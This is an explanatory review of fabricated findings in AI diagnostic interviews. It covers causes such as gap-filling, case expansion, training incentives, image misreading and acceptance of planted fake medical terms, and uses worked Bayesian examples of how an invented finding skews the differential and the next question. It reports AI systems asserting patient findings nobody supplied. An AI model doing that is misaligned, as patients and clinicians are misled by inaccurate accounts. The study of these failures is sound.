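# Fabricated findings in AI differential diagnosis and their effect on follow-up questions and final accuracy

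## How a language model takes a history, and what counts as fabrication

A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce new text, and developers now build these models into systems that interview patients and propose diagnoses. A fabricated finding is a detail about the patient that the system states or relies on without support from the conversation or the medical record. It may be a symptom, a physical sign visible to an examiner, a test result, or part of the patient's history, such as an earlier illness. Researchers usually call this hallucination, a term that also covers invented references, outdated guidelines and incorrect medical claims. Those failures need different remedies, so it matters which kinds a study counted.

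Doctors call the interview history taking, and they rely on it heavily for diagnosis. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) repeat a common belief that in some settings the history alone yields 60 to 80% of diagnoses. During the interview, the doctor keeps a differential diagnosis, or "differential", a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings. Each answer can reorder the list, and the order helps the doctor choose what to ask next.

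### The diagnostic loop

Suppose a patient's opening complaint, typed into a chat window, is shortness of breath and a sharp chest pain when breathing in. Three conditions are candidates. Pneumonia, an infection of the lung, can inflame the lung's lining so that each breath hurts. A pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in an artery of the lung, can cause the same pain and breathlessness, and it can be fatal. Chest-wall pain comes from the muscles, ribs or cartilage and is usually harmless. The patient has pneumonia, but the opening message doesn't contain enough information to establish that.

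The system then works in a loop. It records the findings so far, which at this point are the pain and the breathlessness, derives a differential from them, and checks whether they are enough for a diagnosis. If they are not, it asks a question whose answer should help to separate the candidates, such as whether the patient has had a fever. It adds the answer to the findings, revises the differential, and decides again whether to ask another question or stop.

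Developers build this loop in different ways. Google's AMIE, which Tu and colleagues describe, makes several model calls before each reply. The first summarises the patient's positive and negative symptoms and relevant history, lists a differential, notes missing information and rates confidence in the differential. The next drafts a reply with further questions. The last revises the draft against a set of criteria, one of which is to avoid misstating the patient's facts. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that maintains a structured patient profile throughout the chat. The profile lists symptoms present and absent, past illnesses, medications and prioritised knowledge gaps. The system then asks questions to fill those gaps and reduce uncertainty in the differential. The patient does not see the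 differential at this stage.

*ProbMedTOD* (Saley, Gurnani and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between language models and a Bayesian network, a graph that links risk factors, diseases and symptoms and attaches a probability to each link. After each answer, a search step finds the symptoms and risk factors that the patient's words might refer to ("can't catch my breath" matches "dyspnea"), and a language model marks each one as confirmed, denied or unmentioned. The network uses the confirmed and denied findings to calculate a probability for every disease. Another model call uses those probabilities and the dialogue to either write the next question or end the interview.

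The third label, "unmentioned", applies to findings that nobody has brought up. If fever is unmentioned, a record that lists either "fever" or "no fever" contains a fabricated finding. Invented negatives are easy to overlook because they look like routine thoroughness, but they also count as evidence for or against a disease.

The loop also needs a stopping rule. *MedKGI* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) allows at most 20 questions. If the differential stays the same for a set number of turns, the system prompts the model to look for a symptom that could refute the current hypothesis, and the model gives its diagnosis if no such symptom exists. Diagnosing before the evidence is sufficient is premature closure. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients. Before giving its assessment, AMIE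 summarised its understanding to the patient and invited corrections. The summary shows patients the findings, when they would otherwise see only the questions.

All this differs from the format of a medical exam, which many benchmarks for language models follow. An exam question supplies the whole case in one paragraph and asks for one answer. Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *MEDIQ*, convert such questions into interviews, and one of their examples makes the difference plain. A 40-year-old woman has trouble falling asleep, little appetite and constant tiredness. The exam version goes on to mention hopelessness, poor concentration, a weight loss of 8.8 pounds and a habit of drinking wine instead of eating, and then asks for the best treatment. In the interactive version the model starts with the woman's age, sex and main complaint. It has to obtain the rest from a simulated patient,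 a program that answers questions from the hidden case record. Li and colleagues write $K_t$ for what the model has to work with after turn $t$ and $r_t$ for the facts in the latest answer, so that

$$K_t = K_{t-1} \cup r_t .$$

At each turn the model either asks or answers, and ideally it answers only once $K_t$ covers the facts that the question requires.

During an interview, a fabricated finding in the system's record of the case can affect which true facts it learns, because its questions depend on that record. This cannot happen in an exam, where one paragraph gives all the facts before the model answers, so a reader can check any claim against that paragraph.

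### A definition in sets

Suppose that after the opening message the model writes a summary for its own use that lists sharp chest pain on breathing, breathlessness and calf swelling, although the patient never mentioned a calf.

Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MedBench v5*, a benchmark that follows unsupported claims through a whole consultation, supply a notation that fits the case. Let $R_t$ be the set of clinical facts released up to turn $t$, and let $Z_t$ be the set of factual claims in the model's output at that turn. The unsupported claims are then

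$$H_t = \{\, z \in Z_t : R_t \text{ does not support } z \,\}.$$

After the opening message, $R_1$ contains the chest pain and the breathlessness. $Z_1$ contains both of these and the calf swelling, so $H_1$ contains only the calf swelling.

The subscript $t$ means that each claim is judged against the facts available when the model made it. If the model records a swollen calf at turn one and the patient first reports it at turn five, the entry was still unsupported when it was made, and the model made a lucky guess. An entry is a fabrication if the system treated something as known that nobody had told it, so a fabricated finding can be true. Some patients, for example, do have a swollen calf but don't think it worth mentioning.

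$H_t$ remains too wide for the present purpose, because $Z_t$ includes every factual claim in the output. A sentence such as "clots in the lung often start in the leg" appears nowhere in the conversation either, and it is sound medicine. So let $P_t$ be the part of $Z_t$ that asserts findings about this particular patient. The fabricated findings at turn $t$ are

$$F_t = P_t \cap H_t .$$

Even this misses some cases, since a model can rely on a finding without stating it. For example, it might move embolism to the top of the list as though the calf were swollen, but never mention swelling. An evaluator who works only from the text can't count these unstated findings.

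Ding and colleagues use a broader definition. The judge in their benchmark, a language model that scores another model's output, also marks a claim as unsupported when it contradicts the case or is inconsistent with the "gold-standard trajectory", the benchmark's reference course for the case. From these counts they compute ratios for how often such claims arise, persist and reach the final diagnosis. A claim that contradicts the case fits the narrow definition if it concerns a finding. But a model that ranks chest-wall pain first in the present case, using only the two findings the patient reported, departs from the reference answer without inventing anything. A total that includes such departures is therefore not a count of fabricated findings.

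### Errors that resemble fabrication

Fabricated findings are most often confused with wrong medical knowledge. *CuraView* (2026), a paper on checking hospital discharge summaries, uses an older distinction between factual hallucinations, which contradict established knowledge, and faithfulness hallucinations, which are inconsistent with the source document. A fabricated finding belongs with the faithfulness hallucinations. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, give a clear example of a factual hallucination, in which a model recommends tetracycline for a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, although amoxicillin would be safe and effective. The model may have every fact about the woman right. Checking a drug reference would reveal this error, but a finding about a particular patient, such as a swollen calf,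 can't be checked in a textbook.

Many evaluators group invented findings with other medical errors. Kim and colleagues define medical hallucination as "any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content", which covers bad drug advice, wrong diagnoses and invented symptoms. Tu and colleagues asked specialist physicians to highlight confabulations, which they defined as passages that were non-factual or referred to information absent from the conversation. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), an evaluation of an AI dental hygiene coach, gives model judges more precise instructions. It tells them to look for invented history, symptoms, measurements and medications, among other things. It adds that general clinical knowledge is not automatically a hallucination, and that a reasonable recommendation is not one merely because the scenario left it out.

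Legitimate inference is harder to separate from fabrication, because clinical notes are full of it. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) sorts the claims in a note by their relation to what the patient and physician said. Direct statements and paraphrases count as supported, so "pain after every meal" may become "postprandial pain". Reasonable inferences also pass, such as "likely peptic ulcer disease" from burning pain in the upper abdomen and the use of antacids. Claims with no basis in the conversation fail, and so do contradictions. These last two categories overlap in practice. The scheme's example of a baseless claim, a family history of diabetes in a patient who reported no family history, is also a contradiction.

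It can be hard to decide whether a statement counts as fabricated. In a case that Kim and colleagues reproduce, a patient denied edema (swelling from trapped fluid), and the model's summary stated that she denied leg swelling. Kim and colleagues class the leg swelling as a hallucinated symptom because edema can affect any part of the body. That classification is debatable, since a patient who denies edema altogether has also denied it in the legs. If she had reported edema without saying where, "leg swelling" would clearly have added a detail she didn't give.

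In history taking, a better test for fabrication is the direction of the inference. A differential is meant to reason from findings to a disease, so a system can fairly infer "possible pulmonary embolism" from chest pain and breathlessness. It should reason from a suspected disease back to a finding only to decide what to ask. Embolism often occurs with a swollen calf, so a system that suspects embolism should ask about the calf. If it records the swelling without asking, it has fabricated a finding by treating what it expected as a fact about the patient.

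An omission is the opposite error. If the summary leaves out the breathlessness, the record lacks a fact that is in $R_1$, and rereading the conversation would recover it. Missing information never entered $R_t$, because nobody asked or the patient held it back, so a further question may help. Omissions and missing information both leave a gap in the record that could prompt a question, whereas a fabricated finding fills the gap and removes that prompt.

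False input comes from outside the model. In *MedDialBench*, Luo, Jiang and Wu (2026) script simulated patients to mislead the system that interviews them. In one example, the patient has a harmless form of inner-ear vertigo, but the script adds slurred speech and blurred vision, which point towards a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply. Another script has the patient conceal how short the dizzy spells are. Luo and colleagues call inventing symptoms "information pollution" and concealing information "information deficit". The slurred speech enters $R_t$ as soon as the patient reports it. If the model repeats it, comparing the model's summary with the transcript will not reveal the error, because the summary matches what the patient said.

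Whether a finding counts as fabricated can also depend on the simulation's rules. Saley and colleagues' standard simulated patient answers "no" when asked about anything the case note doesn't mention, whereas one version in Li and colleagues' work declines to answer. If a model asks about calf swelling and the note doesn't mention it, the first patient's answer makes "no calf swelling" a released fact. With the second patient, the finding stays unknown, and a model that records "no calf swelling" has fabricated it.

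A system can reach a wrong diagnosis with or without inventing a fact. It may weigh two true findings badly and wrongly settle on chest-wall pain. It may also invent a swollen calf and still correctly diagnose pneumonia because later answers outweigh the error. Final accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of how much the system fabricated.

### Where the invented line enters the loop

In the chest-pain case, the system adds the calf swelling when it records the findings, before it forms a differential. This fabricated entry has the same form as the two genuine ones, and nothing distinguishes it from them unless the system stores the patient's own words beside each finding.

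The system then forms its differential as it should for a patient with a swollen calf. Clots that reach the lung often form in the deep veins of the leg, where they can make the calf swell, so pulmonary embolism moves up the list and pneumonia and chest-wall pain move down. How far they move depends on the probabilities the system attaches to each finding. The reasoning at this step can be entirely correct.

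The system chooses its next question based on the new ranking of diagnoses. It may now ask about recent surgery, a long journey or earlier clots, and put off the questions about fever and cough that would have favoured pneumonia. If the patient truthfully reports a long flight, that genuine finding appears to corroborate the invented calf swelling. If not, the system has used a turn and the calf swelling is still on the list. The system may also stop asking questions too early, because the record looks more complete and the leading diagnosis better supported than they really are.

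The system's design partly determines whether the false entry survives to the next turn. The system of Wang and colleagues updates a stored record from the patient's latest message, so an entry stays until something removes it. AMIE, as Tu and colleagues describe it, writes its summary from the conversation at each turn, so the false entry may disappear unless the system has already mentioned the calf in a message, making it part of the conversation. Asking the patient directly about the calf would expose the error at any point, as would reading a summary back to the patient, if the patient notices the extra item and objects.

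## Where false findings come from

The calf swelling in the chest-pain case could have entered the system's record in several ways. The model may have filled in a field for a leg examination that nobody had done. It may have listed pulmonary embolism as a possible diagnosis and then added a sign that often accompanies it. It may have misread a scan or an old note. Or someone may have supplied a false detail, which the model accepted and built on. The entry would look the same in each case, but fixing one cause may not fix the others.

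*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, gives a broader list of causes for hallucination in general: missing knowledge, ambiguous prompts, unsupported inference, retrieval errors, conflicting context and manipulated inputs. Missing knowledge is an unlikely cause of the invented calf swelling, which a model may add because it has good information about embolism.

### Filling a gap

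In a hospital project in Taiwan, for example, developers added a language model to the software nurses use to write handover notes, which summarise each patient for the next shift. According to *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*, the model had to extract vital signs into a fixed structure, but in testing it sometimes produced an average body temperature that wasn't in the source record. The developers instructed the model not to add new values and required a nurse to confirm every note, but still judged the risk unacceptable. They removed the function and had the software display the recorded vital signs directly. The model seemed more reliable at summarising radiology and examination reports, where it had to select text rather than supply a number.

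A temperature of about 37 °C is a good guess for most patients, so a reader is unlikely to question it. In the chest-pain case, a made-up normal temperature would still do harm, because it counts against pneumonia.

Models also invent findings when an entire image is missing. In *MIRAGE* (2026), researchers asked models that handle both text and images about images they had never supplied. The models described these images in detail and reported clinical findings that were skewed towards disease, which the researchers call "mirage reasoning". When the researchers explicitly told the models to guess without an image, their scores on the test questions fell markedly, which the researchers interpret as a shift to more conservative answering. The image was missing both times, so the difference came from the wording of the request, since asking what an X-ray shows implies that there is one.

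When an AI system interviews a patient, the missing information it makes up is often the patient's next answer. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, published in February 2026, tested OpenManus, an agent system (a language model that plans and carries out a series of steps), in simulated consultations. The researchers counted statements the patient never made and measurements nobody took. In cases adapted from medical exam questions, they found 728 such fabrications, an average of 3.4 per case, and 97.2% of cases contained at least one. Two modified versions still averaged 2.4 and 2.2 per case. The system produced these fabrications even though nobody had planted false information in the cases. A separate filter blocked most of them.

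Language models probably invent findings partly because they learn from complete dialogues. In a transcript, the patient's answer follows the doctor's question, so a model that has just asked a question tends to write the answer too, unless something makes it stop and wait.

### Adding the usual companions of a disease

Many diseases often occur with certain other conditions, and a model may write these down alongside the facts it received. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, call this "case expansion". The model preserves the patient's actual course but adds diagnoses, coexisting illnesses or details of treatment. In the study, sixteen models, all available by 1 September 2025, each wrote reports on 60 real outpatient cases from Chinese hospitals, and 60 physicians wrote reports on six cases each. Five senior specialists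 then scored the reports without knowing who or what had written them.

For a patient with kidney disease, the physicians concentrated on chronic nephritis (inflammation of the kidneys), blood in the urine, poor kidney function and damage from high blood pressure. GPT-5 added atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm), a raised level of uric acid and a history involving anticoagulants (drugs that prevent clots). These additions make medical sense together because doctors often prescribe anticoagulants for atrial fibrillation, and failing kidneys often let uric acid build up. For another patient, who had a cough and a feeling of obstruction in the throat, Gemini 2.5 Pro added insomnia, then included a herb for it in the prescription.

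These examples are weaker evidence than they first appear. Xie and colleagues describe the additions by contrast with the physicians' reports, but a physician may leave out a true finding that has little to do with the complaint. For a patient with palpitations, the model Doubao-1.6-Thinking added an enlarged left ventricle and a calcified heart valve. Doctors usually find both on ultrasound, and the study's case files include ultrasound results, so these findings may have come from the patient's file. Checking that file is the only way to tell whether the model invented them. The safety review was also qualitative, so it didn't measure how often case expansion occurred.

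### Why training favours both errors

Gap-filling and case expansion both follow quite naturally from the way developers build language models. They first train the model to predict the next word of existing text. For a text with words $w_1, \dots, w_n$, training adjusts the model's internal numbers, $\theta$, to reduce

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}).$$

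The sum is small when the model gives a high probability to each word the author wrote. Kim and colleagues trace medical hallucinations partly to this training objective. Nothing in the formula refers to a patient. The model learns to produce "left calf swollen" from the words before it, without seeing the calf that the doctor looked at.

Suppose that among notes on suspected embolism that describe the calves, 30% report swelling and 70% report none. When a model that has learned these frequencies describes the calves in its own summary, it will write "swollen" about 30% of the time and "not swollen" the rest of the time. If nobody has examined this patient's legs, either entry is a fabricated finding, even if it happens to be right. The accurate entry would be "not examined", but doctors often leave out what they didn't check, so the model has seen fewer examples of it.

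When a model expands a case, the words before position $i$ also include the text it has already written. After it writes "suspected embolism", a swollen calf becomes more probable in the next sentence, much as it would in a note where a doctor had confirmed the clot.

After this stage, developers train the model further on answers that people or automatic graders have scored. In Till (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to detect and mitigate hallucinations*, a consultancy's blog post, part of the blame falls on training that rewards confident guessing even where the model lacks the knowledge. Simple arithmetic shows how that can happen. Imagine a grader who awards one point for each correct entry in a summary and nothing for a wrong entry or a blank. If a guess has probability $p$ of being right, filling the field earns $p$ points on average and leaving it empty earns none, so it always pays to guess.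 If the grader deducts $c$ points for a wrong entry, guessing pays when

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With a three-point penalty for a wrong entry, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right. A normal temperature in a patient who seems well could easily be that likely, even if nobody measured it. Penalising wrong entries therefore discourages wild guesses but not the fabrications most likely to be true. To remove those too, the grader has to check whether the conversation or record supports each entry, even when the entry is true.

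Expert readers may not score reports that way. In Xie and colleagues' study, GPT-5 wrote the longest reports of any model, and specialists scored them on average 0.627 points higher than the physicians' reports on a five-point scale. A longer report doesn't necessarily contain more fabricated findings, but training a model on such scores would do little to discourage additions like the atrial fibrillation.

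Work on images has tested the training explanation directly. In ordinary training, each question comes with the correct image, so the model is never corrected for answering when the image is blank or belongs to another case. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that the model then answers as if it had filled in the image from the question. The researchers retrained ten base models, in 15 configurations, with a method that includes contrasting the correct image for a question with incorrect ones. Before retraining, the models gave ungrounded answers to between 45.0% and 88.2% of questions with invalid images, compared with between 2.9% and 18.1% afterwards.

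The researchers checked their automatic judge against 420 human labels, which makes the drop more credible. Ungrounded answers to blank images disappeared. Most of the remaining errors involved real images of the right kind that didn't match the question, such as another patient's scan. The retrained models also declined to answer some questions with valid images. Since only the training changed, the result is good evidence that the missing training examples were a major cause, at least for images. The same may not hold when a patient leaves a question unanswered.

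Gaps in medical knowledge may not be the main cause of false findings, since models with extra medical training hallucinated more than general-purpose ones in a comparison of 11 models by Kim and colleagues. The general-purpose models gave answers free of hallucination 76.6% of the time, against 51.3% for the medical models. Kim and colleagues also attribute 64 to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to failures of reasoning rather than missing knowledge. Both results use their broad definition of hallucination, so they don't show what share of fabricated findings comes from poor reasoning.

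Another weakness of the comparison between model types is that a medical model may be built on a smaller or older general model. Xie and colleagues' results suggest that medical training can improve a strong model but may not be enough to make a weak one perform well. Three of their four specialised models scored well below the physicians, and one, BianCang, gave the same traditional diagnosis in 42 of 60 cases. The fourth, BenCao, which the researchers built by adapting GPT-4o, scored higher than GPT-4o itself.

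### Misreading an image or a record

Sometimes the model has the right image or document but misreports its contents. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 180 images from a German university hospital, split equally between X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Each model interpreted every image twice, once alone and once with the patient's age, sex and main complaint, for a total of 2,520 assessments. Two radiologists checked the answers for hallucinations, meaning reported findings that were absent from the image or mistakes about the type of scan or part of the body.

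Hallucinations occurred in 74.4% of the assessments. Almost all were invented findings, such as a compression fracture in a normal spine scan, while mistakes about the scan or body part occurred in 4.6%. Gemini 2.0 had the lowest overall rate, at 51.7%, and Perplexity AI the highest, at 82.8%. The researchers used the models between December 2024 and March 2025, so these rates apply to an old generation of systems.

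The hallucination rate was 81.4% for images without clinical context and 67.4% with context. One passage in the study gives the first rate as 83.5%, but the count beside it is 1,026 of 1,260, which is 81.4%. The counts for the individual models also add up to 1,026.

The context may not be the only cause of the 14-percentage-point fall in invented findings. When the researchers supplied it, they also asked the model which imaging finding had led to its diagnosis. They didn't ask this in the other reading. The question might have prompted more invented findings, so the true effect of context could be larger. But having to justify its answer might also have made the model describe the image more carefully, so the effect could instead be smaller.

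The radiologists also judged whether the findings a model described were plausible for the diagnosis it had given, whether or not the image showed them. For Gemini 2.0, 95.6% of the descriptions were plausible, yet 43.3% of its answers contained a hallucination even when it had the clinical context. Its descriptions fitted the diagnosis better than the image, as one would expect if the model settled on a diagnosis first and then described the findings that usually go with it.

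The same process could explain why context helped. When the models had the patient's details, their diagnostic accuracy rose from 10.6% to 24.0%, and they often cited the symptoms or the patient's age and sex as grounds for the diagnosis. A finding derived from the correct diagnosis is more likely to be in the image, even if the model relied little on the image to produce it.

Calling all of these errors misreadings may be too generous. A model that reports a fracture in a normal spine may have misjudged a shadow, or the image may have had no effect on its answer. Repeating the question with a blank image would help distinguish the two. If the model reports the fracture again, it didn't need the original image to do so.

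A model can misreport a patient's history even when it repeats words that appear in the written record. In *Med-HEAL*, Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026) asked BioMistral-7B, a small medical model, 962 questions about hospital discharge summaries. It answered 74.1% correctly when the patient had one summary, 62.3% with two and 38.9% with three. One of their examples of typical errors is giving the operation from a patient's first admission when asked about the second. Another is giving pneumonia, the initial working diagnosis, as the final diagnosis of a patient with confirmed heart failure. A search of the record would find both the operation and the word "pneumonia", so a checker also has to compare dates and distinguish suspected from confirmed diagnoses.

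Liao and colleagues' counts don't establish their conclusion that most of the errors came from failing to combine evidence and fewer came from invention. A model judge labelled 98.0% of the wrong answers as factual errors, 82.2% as incomplete reasoning and 5.2% as fabricated sources, with some answers in several categories. An operation that never took place could count as a factual error, so the 5.2% doesn't measure how often findings were invented. The researchers also chose BioMistral partly because it is prone to hallucination, so its accuracy is a poor guide to that of stronger models.

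In a study by Kim and colleagues, physicians reviewing model answers about published hospital cases found one that wrongly listed an irregular pulse among the patient's findings in the emergency department. The model might have misread the record or added to it, and it can be impossible to tell which from the answer. Systems in which several models exchange notes create more opportunities for misreading.

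### Accepting a false detail from outside

A false finding can already be in the case description when the model receives it. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested how models respond to such input in *Large Language Models Demonstrate Widespread Hallucinations for Clinical Decision Support*, published in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025. They used 300 case descriptions designed by physicians, each with one invented medical term. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign".

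Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes how researchers submitted the cases to six language models in two rounds. In the first round, the models received no special guidance. In the second, the researchers added a one-line warning to the prompt that the information provided might be inaccurate. An answer counted as a hallucination if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid medical information. An answer passed if it expressed uncertainty, flagged the detail as possibly wrong or avoided mentioning it.

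Without the warning, the models failed in 50% to 82.7% of cases, according to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025). A version of DeepSeek did worst. GPT-4o did best, failing in 53% of cases, so the 50% figure presumably comes from a subset of the tests. The models often wrote confident explanations of conditions that don't exist.

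The warning lowered the average error rate across all six models by a third, from 66% to 44%, though one of the researchers described the errors as cut "nearly in half". Only GPT-4o's rate fell by more than half, from 53% to 23%.

The researchers also tried lowering the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, but it made no real difference. At a low temperature, a model stays closer to its most probable continuation. After a question about "serum neurostatin", that continuation may well be an explanation of the test, in which case less randomness would make the mistake more consistent.

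An overlapping team repeated the test on a newer model in *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. A warning prompt lowered GPT-5's rate to 7.67%, a much stronger response than GPT-4o's. GPT-5 could evidently treat most of the invented terms as doubtful, but it usually didn't without the warning. The warning supplied no medical knowledge, so a lack of such knowledge can't explain the difference.

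A model passes this test if it silently leaves out the invented term, but that doesn't always make a consultation safer, because the error stays in the record and nobody learns of it. For diagnosis, it would be more useful to flag the doubtful entry or ask the patient about it. The warning could also make a model doubt real findings that are merely unusual. Measuring that effect would require true cases that contain rare but genuine terms.

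Studies from 2026 extend this work to other kinds of falsehood, so their results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes tests of nine models with more than a million prompts. Some prompts contained a real discharge summary to which the researchers had added one fabricated recommendation. The models could repeat false claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes. A fabricated recommendation is false input in a broad sense, but it concerns what doctors should do, so a model could accept it without getting any fact about the patient wrong.

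*Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on another experiment led by Mount Sinai, with 20 models. Brief safety reminders lowered the rate of potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the models improved. The researchers measured the models' responses to prepared clinical instructions, so the result supports the general value of reminders but doesn't show whether the models invented fewer findings.

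### Why planted errors don't give a spontaneous rate

It would be easy to read the 66% average as meaning that models fabricate something in two cases out of three. The experiment measured something narrower, the chance that a model accepts a false detail once somebody has put one in front of it. Let $a$ be that chance, let $q$ be the share of real cases that contain false input, and let $s$ be the chance that the model invents a finding when its input is clean. Then the share of cases with a false finding from either source is roughly

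$$q\,a + (1-q)\,s,$$

if one ignores spontaneous inventions in the cases that already contain false input. An experiment that plants an error in every case sets $q$ to 1, and $s$ disappears from the formula. Suppose that 2% of real cases contain a comparable falsehood. An acceptance rate of 66% then contributes false findings in about 1.3% of cases. The spontaneous rate could be far below that or far above it, and the experiment would look exactly the same.

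The errors differ in content as well. An invented test name requires a model to recognise that the test doesn't exist. Spontaneous fabrications tend to be ordinary findings, such as a normal temperature or a swollen calf, which a model is likely to produce because they're so common. A model could learn to reject every fictitious term and still make up a temperature. A model that only repeats the planted detail hasn't made an unsupported claim, because the detail was in its input. If it goes on to explain the fictitious test, it mostly adds false medical knowledge and no new finding about the patient.

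Serious errors can be much more common when a question contains a planted falsehood. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which referred to something that doesn't exist. The most serious class of error appeared in 26.7% of answers to those 45 questions and in 1.8% of answers to the rest.

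Neither the 1.8% nor the 66% is a general estimate of spontaneous fabrication. The 1.8% covers only serious errors, and orthodontics questions leave few gaps in a patient's history to fill. OpenManus had many such gaps in its simulated consultations, where 97.2% of cases contained at least one invented statement or measurement before filtering. To estimate the rate for a particular diagnostic system, an evaluator would have to run it on cases with accurate input and compare every finding it records with what the patient or the file had supplied by then.

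The difference also affects the choice of remedy. A warning that the input may be inaccurate directs the model's attention to what other people have said and gives no instruction about findings the model adds itself. The fall from 65% to 7.67% in GPT-5's acceptance of planted terms is therefore no reason to expect a similar fall in invented findings such as calf swelling.

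## How a false finding changes the differential and the next question

If the invented calf swelling stays in the record of the patient with chest pain, the system ranks pulmonary embolism too high and may ask a less useful next question. Whether the question is less useful depends on how strongly calf swelling suggests embolism and how likely each disease seemed before the false finding was added. We can calculate both effects in a small example with made-up numbers.

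### The effect on the differential

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising probabilities after a new finding. Let $P(d)$ be the probability of disease $d$ before the finding, and let $P(e \mid d)$ be the chance that a patient with that disease has finding $e$, known as the likelihood. The revised probability is

$$P(d \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid d)\,P(d)}{\sum_{d'} P(e \mid d')\,P(d')} .$$

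The sum in the denominator makes the revised probabilities add up to 1.

The numbers in the next table are illustrative and don't come from clinical data. The example assumes that exactly one of the three conditions is responsible, and that findings are independent of each other among patients with the same disease. Real findings can violate the second assumption. For instance, a long period of immobility can make a leg swell without any clot.

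| | Embolism | Pneumonia | Chest-wall pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Chance of calf swelling | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance of fever | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Chance of recent immobility | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Probability after the invented swelling | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The last row is calculated from the first two. For embolism, 0.20 × 0.40 is 0.08. For each of the other conditions, 0.40 × 0.05 is 0.02. Dividing by the total of 0.12 gives 67%, 17% and 17%. Embolism, the least likely of the three before, is now four times as likely as either alternative.

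Calf swelling is eight times as common in embolism as in the other two conditions, so recording it multiplies the odds of embolism against each of them by eight. Later answers change the odds further but don't remove that factor.

The invented finding also makes the system more certain. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

$$H(P) = -\sum_d P(d)\log_2 P(d),$$

which is expressed in bits. Two equally likely diseases give an entropy of 1 bit. For $K$ equally likely diseases it is $\log_2 K$, and a yes-or-no question can remove at most 1 bit, as *MoBayes* (2026), a paper on a diagnostic system that keeps probability calculations separate from the language model, notes in working out how many questions an interview needs. The starting probabilities in the example have an entropy of 1.52 bits. After the invented swelling it is 1.25 bits, so uncertainty has fallen by 0.27 bits although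 nobody has learned anything about the patient. An evaluator who measured progress by falling entropy would count the fabrication as a useful step.

### The effect on the next question

A good question is one whose answer is likely to reduce this uncertainty. Expected information gain makes that precise. For a question $q$ with possible answers $a$, it is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H(P) - \sum_a P(a \mid q)\, H\big(P(\cdot \mid a, q)\big).$$

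For each possible answer, the system calculates the probabilities it would assign to the diagnoses and the entropy of those probabilities. It then averages these entropies, weighted by the probability of each answer, and subtracts the average from the current entropy. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces this measure to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley on choosing experiments.

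Before any fabrication, the chance of a "yes" to the fever question is 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.05, or 37%. A "yes" would leave 0.70 bits of uncertainty and a "no" would leave 1.33. The weighted average is 1.10 bits, so the expected gain is 0.43 bits. The same steps give the other entries below.

| Question | Expected gain without the invented swelling (bits) | Expected gain with it (bits) |
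|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Recent immobility | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Calf swelling | 0.11 | 0 |

Without the fabrication, the system should ask about fever, which separates pneumonia from both alternatives. The fabricated finding leaves most of the remaining doubt on whether the patient has an embolism, so immobility becomes the better question. The system has followed the correct procedure in both cases. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a paper on whether language models can revise beliefs by Bayes' rule, describes the general mechanism. The gain from a question is calculated from current beliefs, so an error in those beliefs carries over into later choices.

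The patient in the example has pneumonia with a fever and hasn't been immobile. If the record is accurate, the system asks about fever, gets a truthful "yes" and puts pneumonia at 86%. If the record contains the fabricated calf swelling, the system asks about immobility and gets a truthful "no". Embolism then falls from 67% to 40% but still ranks first, with pneumonia and chest-wall pain at 30% each. The entropy is 1.57 bits, slightly more than before the fabrication. A question's expected gain is an average over its possible answers, and this answer happened to increase uncertainty.

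The delay would matter less if the system asked the other question next. After truthful answers to both questions, the probability of pneumonia is 91% with the accurate record and 76% with the false one. Two answers can therefore recover the diagnosis in this example, though its probability remains lower than it should be. The damage is greater if the interview stops after one question or if the patient volunteers nothing. Saley and colleagues instruct their simulated patient to answer only the question asked, so a system that never asks about fever may never receive that information, whereas real patients sometimes mention it unprompted.

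Not every fabricated finding changes the next question. With these numbers, immobility replaces fever as the next question only when the probability of embolism exceeds about 53%. To raise the probability that far, an invented finding would have to be roughly four and a half times as common in embolism as in the other conditions. A weaker one would distort the ranking but leave the next question the same, so a study that looked only at changed questions would miss it.

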